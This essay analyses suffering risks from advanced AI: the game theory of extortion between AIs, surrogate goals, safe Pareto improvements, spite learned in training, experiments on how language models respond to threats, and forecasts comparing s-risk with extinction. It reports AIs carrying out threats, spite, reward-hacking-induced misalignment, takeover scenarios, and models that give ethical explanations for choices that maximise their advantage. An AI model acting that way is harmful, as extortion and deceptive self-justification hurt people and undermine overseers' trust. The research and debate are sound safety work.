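If B gives in to a committed threat with probability p, A's expected gain is 10p − 2(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 1/6. When p is 0.2, the threat fails four times out of five and causes enormous harm each time, but A still gains 0.4 on average. B's average loss is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 82.

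A threat can also be carried out because the target mistakes it for a bluff. B should give in if it thinks A is more than 10% likely to carry out the threat, since a 10% chance of losing 100 is as bad as a certain loss of 10. If A is committed but B is 95% sure that A is bluffing, B will refuse and A will cause the suffering.

Private information can also lead A to carry out threats, even if no one makes a mistake. Suppose one target in ten would never give in, the rest always would, and A can't tell them apart. A gains an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8 per target by threatening everyone, so it does, knowing it will have to carry out a tenth of its threats.

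Two agents can also commit themselves to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before either learns of the other's. Each could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But an opponent that saw the clause could exploit it by demanding more, so each has a reason to leave it out.

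### Whether hatred of suffering creates the incentive to cause it

A's threat works only because B hates suffering. If B were indifferent, it would lose nothing when A carried out the threat, so it would never give in. If B cared ten times as much as in the table, it would lose 1,000, and should give in to a threat only a little over 1% likely to be real. Other things being equal, the more B cares about suffering, the more tempting a target it is.

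In the 2017 LessWrong discussion of s-risks, Christiano argued that almost all s-risks occur because some civilisations hate suffering. He therefore thought it unclear whether someone concerned only with suffering should prefer creating the civilisation that humans would become after reflection to creating a random one.

Wei Dai found it just as plausible that mature civilisations that hate suffering reduce the total amount of it. They might stop it wherever they found it, or make deals with others to prevent it. He thought people know too little about ethics and decision theory to settle the question now, and should keep civilisation going until they can. A well-designed AI could take its time over the question, and if it concluded that such civilisations make matters worse, it could decide not to turn humanity into one. Gloor suggested that this might be too late, because it could be hard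 to get the AI's approach to making decisions exactly right in the first place.

Christiano guessed that mature civilisations of this kind reduce the risk. He thought immature ones probably create much of the incentive for threats but have almost no influence to prevent suffering. He suggested that people worried about s-risks might do better to spread a strong commitment to resist extortion than to spread concern for suffering.

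His "almost all" makes sense only if the main concern is deliberately optimised suffering, as he thought it should be even for people who care only about suffering. Workers who suffer because pain makes them efficient would suffer even if nobody hated their pain. A fanatic who builds a hell for sinners isn't trying to extort anything either.

Threats of this kind also require at least one powerful agent that cares about suffering. If one AI wants paperclips and another wants stamps, they might threaten each other's collections, but neither would gain anything by threatening to cause suffering. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton similarly expect conflict between AIs to do significant damage to the future when at least one of them is sufficiently aligned with human intentions. People who expect every powerful AI to be indifferent to humans therefore have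 little reason to fear such threats.

### Reasons to expect few executed threats

An AI that had defeated all its rivals would have nobody to threaten, except perhaps aliens. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage so quickly that there would be no long wars. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* predicts that several powerful AIs will exist at once, and argues that a single failure of coordination could start a war. Even if most were excellent negotiators, one poor negotiator with perhaps 1% of the others' power might be enough to start one.

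Capable agents also have a strong reason to reach an agreement, because carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off than if A had never made it. AIs might reach agreements more easily than people do, for example by letting each other inspect their code. The post about AI hell suggests that they could use escrow, in which a neutral party holds what each side owes until both have delivered. This would help two AIs that wanted to trade but didn't trust each other, though it wouldn't stop an AI that could get more from threats than from trade.

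Greater intelligence may not prevent conflict between powerful agents. DiGiovanni argues that if advanced AIs are rational in the game theorist's sense, the known causes of war between rational humans should apply to them too. An agent making a threat benefits from seeming more committed than it is, and its target benefits from seeming more stubborn than it is. Each may therefore distrust what the other reveals, even when it is true.

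B could also adopt a policy of never giving in. If A knows this, p is 0 and a committed threat leaves A worse off by 2 on average, so A won't make one. B doesn't have to be completely firm in this example, since the threat leaves A worse off on average as long as B gives in less than one time in six.

But the policy deters A only if A learns of it before committing to the threat. If A has already committed, expecting B to give in, B's refusal triggers the outcome the policy was meant to prevent, even though it would have been irrational for A to threaten a target it knew would refuse.

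B must also be able to tell a threat from hard bargaining. A seller who refuses to lower a price isn't extorting anyone, and an agent that treated all hard bargaining as extortion would miss many good deals. Researchers studying threat-resistant bargaining look for ways to divide the gains from cooperation so that nobody gets a larger share by threatening harm. A commenter on the AI hell post called work on this by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor the most important s-risk research they had seen, although they hadn't evaluated it thoroughly. Even a perfect rule would deter only agents that knew B followed it.

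### Giving an agent something harmless to lose

Another approach accepts that some agents will carry out threats and tries to make those threats harmless. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that builders give an AI so that others will threaten that goal instead of anything people care about. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares it to a honeypot. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar, the decoy term W.

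*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose rival Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

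In the earlier game, B's builders might make B treat some meaningless event as a loss of 100. If A loses 2 by bringing about the event, A's prospects don't change. If p is 0.2, the expected loss to the people B serves falls from 82 to 2, which is the loss from the concessions B still makes. Unlike a policy of refusal, this gives A no reason to object, and the builders don't have to estimate how likely A is to make a threat.

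However, A has to believe that B really cares about the meaningless event. A may also be indifferent between the two threats and choose suffering anyway. DiGiovanni proposes making B care slightly more about the meaningless event, so that A can get the same concession with a threat that takes slightly fewer resources.

The right weight is harder to choose when the two sides have private information, as Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. His later paper, *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), models a threatener that privately knows how much each threat would harm it, including through damage to its reputation and the reactions of third parties. For instance, torturing minds might turn A's neighbours against it, while burning money would not. B's builders may give the surrogate too little weight to deflect the threat of torture if they underestimate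 how attractive that threat is to A, but if they give it too much, A can extract more than before.

### Fighting less destructively

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In another kind, the agents simulate a war instead of fighting it, and honour the result. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

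He also gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One insists on a half share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could agree that if the talks fail, each will try to take over without using the device. Neither would have to lower its demand, and they wouldn't have to agree on what is fair.

DiGiovanni and several colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, each agent would choose an arrangement that leaves no agent worse off than if it had conceded everything. In the game above, B would then lose at most 10 instead of 100. The proof assumes that the agents commit independently, that each can verify how the other would have behaved in different circumstances, and that they have certain expectations of opponents who refuse to take part. DiGiovanni wants to find out which of these assumptions are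 necessary.

Making conflict safer may also encourage agents to risk it, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. If A knows that failed talks will do little damage, it may demand more from the start. Others would then refuse to join an agreement to limit the damage unless they could be sure that joining wouldn't raise A's demands. The agents might also disagree about which agreement to adopt, and would then have to bargain over that too.

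DiGiovanni concedes that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without his organisation's help. He thinks the work is still worthwhile because early AIs or their developers might rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans.

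The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to turn this research into practical requests to AI companies in 2026, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*. DiGiovanni's agenda also includes tests of current models, such as whether they endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. He reports that the models his team has used are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given a lot of background.

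### Spite

Refusal and surrogate goals both depend on A preferring not to carry out its threat. Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, in at least some circumstances, it wants to get satisfaction from frustrating others' preferences. Suppose A gets satisfaction worth 3 from B's suffering. Carrying out the threat then brings A a net gain of 1 instead of a loss of 2. B can believe the threat even if A hasn't committed itself, and refusing no longer deters A, because A gains whether B gives in or refuses. A would also have no use for a harmless substitute for B's suffering.

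A spiteful agent would gain by causing the suffering even after its target conceded, so the target has less reason to give in. A vengeful agent that enjoys hurting only those who refuse it avoids this problem and would be a more effective extortionist.

Macé and colleagues suggest four ways in which training could produce spite:

- Other agents may give in to an AI they believe to be spiteful, so spite earns it a higher reward.
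- If only the highest scorer succeeds, an AI can win by harming its rivals.
- An AI may learn to retaliate by imitating people who do so even when it doesn't benefit them.
- An AI may generalise badly from its training. If the prospect of a very harsh punishment keeps every other agent in line, the AI never has to use it during training, and nothing corrects its severity.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* raises a similar concern about tournaments that reward programs for their rank, because a program can move up by making another fail. Developers could reward absolute scores instead. Macé and colleagues also suggest filtering vengeful behaviour out of the human examples that AIs imitate, and replacing some zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills.

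These measures could backfire, because developers sometimes want an AI to punish cheating, and rivals might offer worse deals to an aligned AI that seemed less spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect the effect on deals to be fairly small. They think work against spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm, but they aren't confident that anyone can reliably shape the preferences of a misaligned AI.

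The Center on Long-Term Risk has since begun testing such ideas on language models. In 2025 it investigated whether training models on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, makes them spiteful in other situations. It had not published the results when it wrote its annual review. Its researchers also contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment and found that training on examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, can cause such misalignment too.

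### How language models respond to threats

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to generate scenarios, corrected them by hand and kept 101. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory. In one version the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in another it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas. The aim was for a model to give in to money-burning threats exactly as often as it had given in to ordinary ones, without becoming more willing to give in to pointless ones.

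Only explaining the surrogate goal to a model worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked best, closely followed by a method that uses three separate prompts. The model first checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version. Because the final prompt doesn't contain the surrogate threat, the model can't reason that burning money is harmless and ignore it.

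The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which someone might burn money for reasons unrelated to a threat, to check that the models wouldn't start opposing, for example, an art installation that burned banknotes. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

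The models were from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and could only give in or refuse. In early trials, some seemed inclined never to give in, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers added instructions to make the responses more varied and sensible, so the final results are weak evidence of how readily models give in by default. The experiment also tested only how the target of a threat responds, and it would be at least as useful to know whether an AI making threats would switch from real harm to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

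Experiments on punishment could help show whether AIs would carry out threats when they have nothing to gain. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) uses a game in which a model has given a partner 50 points and received nothing in return. The model can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. The game ends after that, so the punishment can't make the partner behave better in a later round.

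A purely strategic agent should punish more when it expects to deal with the same partner again. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), larger GPT models more often recommended proportionate punishments and the rejection of stingy offers. But describing the interaction as longer or shorter made no significant difference to their recommendations overall. The models may have been repeating human ideas of fairness without calculating what a punishment would achieve. If more capable models do the same, they might carry out threats that a purely strategic agent would drop.

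Models' explanations are not a reliable guide to how competitive they are. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tested eight language models for envy in games about allocating points. In one version, Llama 4 Maverick showed envy most clearly, acting in its own interest and tending to reduce its peer's points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose the same option every time and gave ethical reasons for it, but that option also maximised their advantage over the other player.

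## How likely is each outcome thought to be?

We can't learn from experiments on today's language models how often powerful agents would carry out threats, let alone how likely an s-risk is overall. For the overall likelihood, we have only a few personal judgements. When someone on LessWrong asked whether researchers had an informed sense of how likely s-risks are compared with extinction, one person replied that there was no consensus, but that people in the field commonly think s-risks very unlikely compared with either extinction or successful alignment. The respondent attributed this view to an older assumption that an s-risk required an accidentally reversed sign. They now found other causes more plausible, especially a sadistic person in control of an obedient AI, but gave no figure.

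### Published estimates

Forecasters have paid more attention to extinction than to astronomical suffering. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people who had predicted geopolitical events unusually well. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the median expert gave a 3% probability of AI causing human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 0.4%. The medians were 12% and 2% for a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The researcher Ben Garfinkel put the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.4%.

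None of these questions is about suffering. The tournament defined catastrophe by deaths, so a regime that tortured everyone but kept them alive wouldn't have qualified. Garfinkel's figure matches the superforecasters', but his is for existential risk, which usually includes some kinds of bad lock-in as well as extinction. None of these forecasts gives a separate probability for bad lock-in. Caviola and Saad came closest to asking experts about suffering, but they asked only about the overall balance of digital minds' welfare.

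Most estimates of the likelihood of s-risks are relative to extinction. Christiano guessed in the 2017 LessWrong discussion that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than existential risks such as extinction. Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks and extinction comparable in both probability and severity, and Daniel argued in his talk that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Only *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* gives a percentage, though it adds that extinction is arguably somewhat likelier.

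| Source | Outcome | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 3% (experts), 0.4% (superforecasters) | Medians of individual forecasts |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% (experts), 2% (superforecasters) | Medians of individual forecasts |
| Garfinkel | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 0.4% | Personal judgement |
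| Greenblatt, 2025 | Human extinction, if AIs take over | About 25% | Judgements about AIs' motives and about war |
| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 | Severe suffering far exceeding Earth's past total, from any cause | Comparable to extinction | Review of possible causes |
| Daniel, 2017 | Suffering that is large relative to expected future suffering | Not much less likely than extinction caused by AI | Examples of what advanced AI might do |
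| *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* | An s-risk between now and shortly after superintelligence, mainly from conflict between AIs | 0.1–10% | Guesses about competition between AIs |
| Christiano, 2017 | An s-risk, apparently one with deliberately optimised suffering | About 1/100 as likely as existential risks | Guess in a forum discussion |
| DiGiovanni | The worst s-risks | Much less likely than extinction | No direct evidence of them, and few agents who want suffering |

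### What the estimates count

Sotala and Gloor count different things from Christiano, so they contradict him less directly than they seem to. Their definition covers any severe suffering on a large enough scale, even if nobody intends it and most people are happy. Much of their case for its likelihood is about futures where suffering arises without anyone intending it. Bostrom once argued that a civilisation able to settle space could probably also make its members' lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor reply that people often don't use the abilities they have. For example, when they wrote, an estimated 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food went to waste.

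They also argue that competition can push a civilisation in directions nobody chose, and that a random change is likely to be bad because a good outcome requires many things to go right at once. They cite psychological research suggesting that bad events affect people more strongly and for longer than good ones. On average, for example, widows don't fully recover their earlier well-being, whereas the benefit of getting married fades almost completely. However, people living in slums report being more satisfied with their lives than one might expect, although someone can be satisfied with a life that contains a lot of pain.

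These are reasons to take unplanned suffering seriously, but they don't show that it is about as likely as extinction. The psychological findings are about humans, and the designers of digital minds could change how strongly those minds react to bad events. Sotala and Gloor say only that the considerations suggest, but don't guarantee, that undirected development could eventually cause massive suffering.

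DiGiovanni's statement is about the *worst* s-risks, so it is compatible with theirs. A future in which a small share of an enormous workforce suffers could be about as likely as extinction, even if a future designed to be as painful as possible were far less likely.

Christiano thought that only optimised suffering should matter, even to someone who cares only about suffering. Of the causes Daniel had discussed, he thought only conflict and unknown causes could plausibly produce it. His ratio therefore seems to be about optimised suffering, though he doesn't say so. To illustrate his reasoning with invented numbers, suppose suffering as a by-product has a 10% probability and would amount to 1 unit, while optimised suffering has a 0.1% probability and would amount to 10,000 units. The expected amounts are 0.1 and 10 units, so optimised suffering contributes a hundred times more to expected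 suffering despite being a hundred times less likely.

If the optimised suffering amounted to only 50 units, its expected amount would be 0.05 and the by-product suffering would matter more. Christiano's view therefore depends on how intense optimised suffering could be and how many resources anyone would devote to it. Gloor expected most of the suffering caused by nearly aligned AI to be accidental, but still extremely bad compared with anything that exists now.

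*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* estimates a 0.1–10% chance of an s-risk, mainly from conflict, including threats. It starts from a 90% chance of a "multipolar takeoff", in which several AIs become very powerful at about the same time, and guesses that an s-risk is between 1% and 10% as likely as that. Multiplying these gives 0.9–9%, which the post widens to its final range. The 90% is based on fairly slow progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which the post concedes could change at any moment. If the chance of a multipolar takeoff were only 10%, the same calculation would give 0.1–1%.

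One participant in the 2017 discussion thought a world of competing superintelligences was unlikely because they expected a single AI to take control quickly. Sotala answered that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees but still have many competing powers. There is even less support for the claim that such competition would lead to an s-risk. Nobody has observed a world like this, and a war between superintelligences might kill everyone instead.

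Christiano's ratio is compatible with only part of the post's range. If existential risk is 20%, the ratio gives an s-risk probability of 0.2%, near the bottom of the range. If existential risk is 3%, it gives 0.03%, well below the range. An s-risk probability of 10% would require an existential risk of 1,000%, which is impossible.

None of these sources gives a separate probability for suffering as a by-product or for an agent that wants suffering for its own sake. The forum guesses about reversed signs cover only one way such an agent could arise and leave out cruel rulers.

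### What future agents will try to bring about

The main reason for thinking s-risks improbable is that people try to make the future good much more often than they try to make it bad. Researchers who worry about s-risks largely accept this. Gloor said in the 2017 discussion that more futures will be optimised for good outcomes than for bad ones. He concluded that people who think pleasure takes no more resources to produce than pain should probably still consider extinction the more important problem, though he found that premise unconvincing.

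*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) builds on this to argue that humanity's descendants would probably do more good than harm by settling space. It compares what future agents will want for others with what we would want after careful reflection. The agents' preferences are "parallel" to ours if they want the same things, "anti-parallel" if they want exactly what we would dread, and "orthogonal" if they care about things that don't matter to us.

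Agents who think carefully about ethics should end up with values fairly close to ours, because they will know more than we do and have more time to reflect. Agents who don't, including misaligned AIs, will most likely have preferences unrelated to ours, since there are far more ways to differ from us than to want the exact opposite. For example, they might not care whether some class of beings is free, but it would be strange for them to want those beings to be unfree.

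Brauner and Grosse-Holz then argue, as Shulman does, that deliberately optimised happiness or misery could outweigh any that arises as a by-product. They note that even in humans, only about a fifth of the body's energy goes to the brain, and only a small part of that supports the most intense experiences. They expect far more resources to go into happy minds than into miserable ones.

Their evidence about human motives is that societies have rules against hurting people but not against helping them, that violence has declined, and that most of the suffering people cause today comes from indifference or laziness. They admit the balance is hard to quantify. They also expect threats to use few resources because carrying one out hurts both sides, although private information and incompatible commitments can make threats worth the risk.

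This argument is about the average value of the future, and is weaker evidence about how likely an s-risk is. Suppose 10% of possible futures are optimised for happiness and score +100, 0.25% are optimised for misery and score −100, and the rest contain incidental suffering and score −1. The average is 10 − 0.25 − 0.90, or about +8.9. But if even a score of −1 means astronomical suffering, about nine futures in ten contain an s-risk. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly say that their optimism doesn't require most futures to be good, only that the good ones contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue. They concede that agents with orthogonal preferences could do enormous harm through side effects, and that many of the most discussed s-risks would arise this way.

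They reach a less optimistic result when they extrapolate from today's world. Their model of humans, farmed animals and wild animals spreading through space gives a positive total if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but a negative total if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An insect with a million neurons would count for about 1/85,000 of a human under the first rule and 1/290 under the second. Changing other uncertain assumptions could also reverse the result.

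### Whether good intentions are enough

In a critique of the article, DiGiovanni doubts that agreement with human values would prevent vast suffering. He argues that civilisations that survive and expand are likely to value existence and the spread of life, so they may create many lives that contain extreme suffering while trying to do good. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in the suffering people cause would not have foreseen factory farming. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues recommend DiGiovanni's critique in their own response to the article.

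He also sees a tension between this optimism and the belief that a good future, unlike a bad one, needs many ingredients at once. People who try to create a good future may use enormous resources and still leave something out. If the futures optimised for happiness in the example above score only +5 because they lack something important, the average falls to 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.90, or about −0.6, even though the probabilities are unchanged. A hedonist who would be content with simple pleasure has no reason to accept this reply.

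Brauner and Grosse-Holz also ask whether humanity's descendants might relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than they cause. Their estimate assumes that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on goals parallel to ours as on goals opposed to ours. DiGiovanni puts the ratio at 10 to 1 at most, which reverses the result. Nobody has measured either ratio, and the difference depends partly on whether one counts well-meant efforts that increase suffering as altruistic.

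Whether altruistic agents would keep their influence is also uncertain. Competition might favour those who care only about their own power. Christiano argues that it would instead favour patience, because an altruist who plans far ahead will also gather resources and try to survive. Brian Tomasik accepts this reasoning, but points out that humane values have only mild control over the present and doubts that they will have much more in the far future. DiGiovanni adds that patience is compatible with almost any goal. A paperclip maximiser would plan for the long term, and a superintelligent sadist could too.

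His critique is most persuasive about suffering as a by-product, because good or indifferent agents could cause that without changing their goals. It is a much weaker reason to think deliberately optimised suffering is likely, because someone would still have to want the suffering or have a use for the threat of it.

### How bad an s-risk would have to be

A less likely outcome can still deserve more attention if it is bad enough. In the 2017 discussion, cousin_it suggested that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely, and concluded that people should focus on s-risks.

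If Christiano's ratio is right, extinction is 100 times as likely as an s-risk. The expected losses from the two are then equal if an s-risk would be 100 times as bad as extinction, with each measured against a good future. We don't need to know either probability to work this out.

If a good future scores +1 and an empty one scores 0, then the loss from extinction, E, is 1. The loss from an s-risk that scores −v is 1 + v. For the two risks to matter equally, v must be 99, which means the s-risk must be as bad as 99 good futures are good.

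Whether an s-risk could be bad enough to pass the threshold depends on how one weighs suffering against happiness. If they count equally and take the same resources to produce, the worst possible future is as bad as the best possible one is good. Compared with the best future, an s-risk would then be at most twice as great a loss as extinction. But suppose the good future we would otherwise get is only 1% as good as the best. If that future scores 1 and extinction scores 0, the worst possible future scores −100 and passes the threshold. Someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally would therefore have to expect a fairly mediocre future, and an s-risk close to the worst possible, to think the threshold would be passed.

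The threshold is much easier to reach for people who give suffering more weight. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* gives its writer's personal exchange rate, which is at least about ten years of extreme bliss for one second of extreme suffering, or roughly 300 million to 1. At that rate, an s-risk would reach the threshold if it contained one second of extreme suffering for every three million seconds of extreme bliss in the good future. The writer admits that the ratio changes a great deal from one imagined scenario to another. If extinction is considered neutral or even good, there is no loss E to compare with, so the calculation doesn't apply.

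Christiano objected to cousin_it's "million times worse" because people who are unsure how bad each outcome is often average the possible ratios between them instead of comparing their expected badness. A 50% chance that one risk is two million times worse than another doesn't make it a million times worse in expectation. If an s-risk is 1,000 units bad, and extinction is equally likely to be 1 unit bad or 1,000, then the s-risk is either 1,000 times as bad as extinction or equally bad, and those ratios average about 500. But the expected badness of extinction is also about 500 units, so the s-risk is only about twice as bad in expectation.

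Christiano's correction still requires a common unit, and there is no agreed way to convert the units of one moral view into those of another. If the uncertainty is about ethics, we could just as well fix extinction at 1 unit and say the s-risk is either 1 or 1,000 units bad, which brings back the ratio of 500. Christiano thinks handling this uncertainty responsibly tends to lead people away from extreme ratios.

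Deciding what to work on also depends on how much anyone can do. Christiano guessed that the available measures against s-risks were perhaps a tenth as effective as those against existential risks. If so, s-risks would have to be 1,000 times as bad as existential risks, rather than 100 times, to warrant as much work. The best measure he could think of was making civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, which he considered less urgent than alignment. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* counters that perhaps a tenth as many people work on s-risks as on alignment. DiGiovanni agrees that neglected problems may offer better opportunities, but finds it unclear whether s-risks are easier to reduce than other long-term risks.

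Reducing one risk can also change another. In his critique, DiGiovanni supposes that if humanity survives, there is a one-in-a-million (0.0001%) chance that it will spread wildlife, or simulations of it, to the equivalent of a million Earth-sized planets. Survival would then add as much expected wild-animal suffering as another Earth, which would cancel the benefit of ending all such suffering on this one.

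Human extinction might not leave the universe empty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that aliens, a later species on Earth or a misaligned AI might settle space instead, and they expect this to be worse than settlement by our descendants. For someone who thinks human settlement would be bad, whether extinction would be better depends on how likely the alternative is. If there were a 20% chance that others would settle the same region after humans died out, their settlement would have to be more than five times as bad for human survival to be the better option. DiGiovanni thinks, very tentatively, that a misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans. But he argues against trying to make extinction more likely, because doing so would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, betray people with other values and perhaps cause catastrophes that humanity survived in a worse state.
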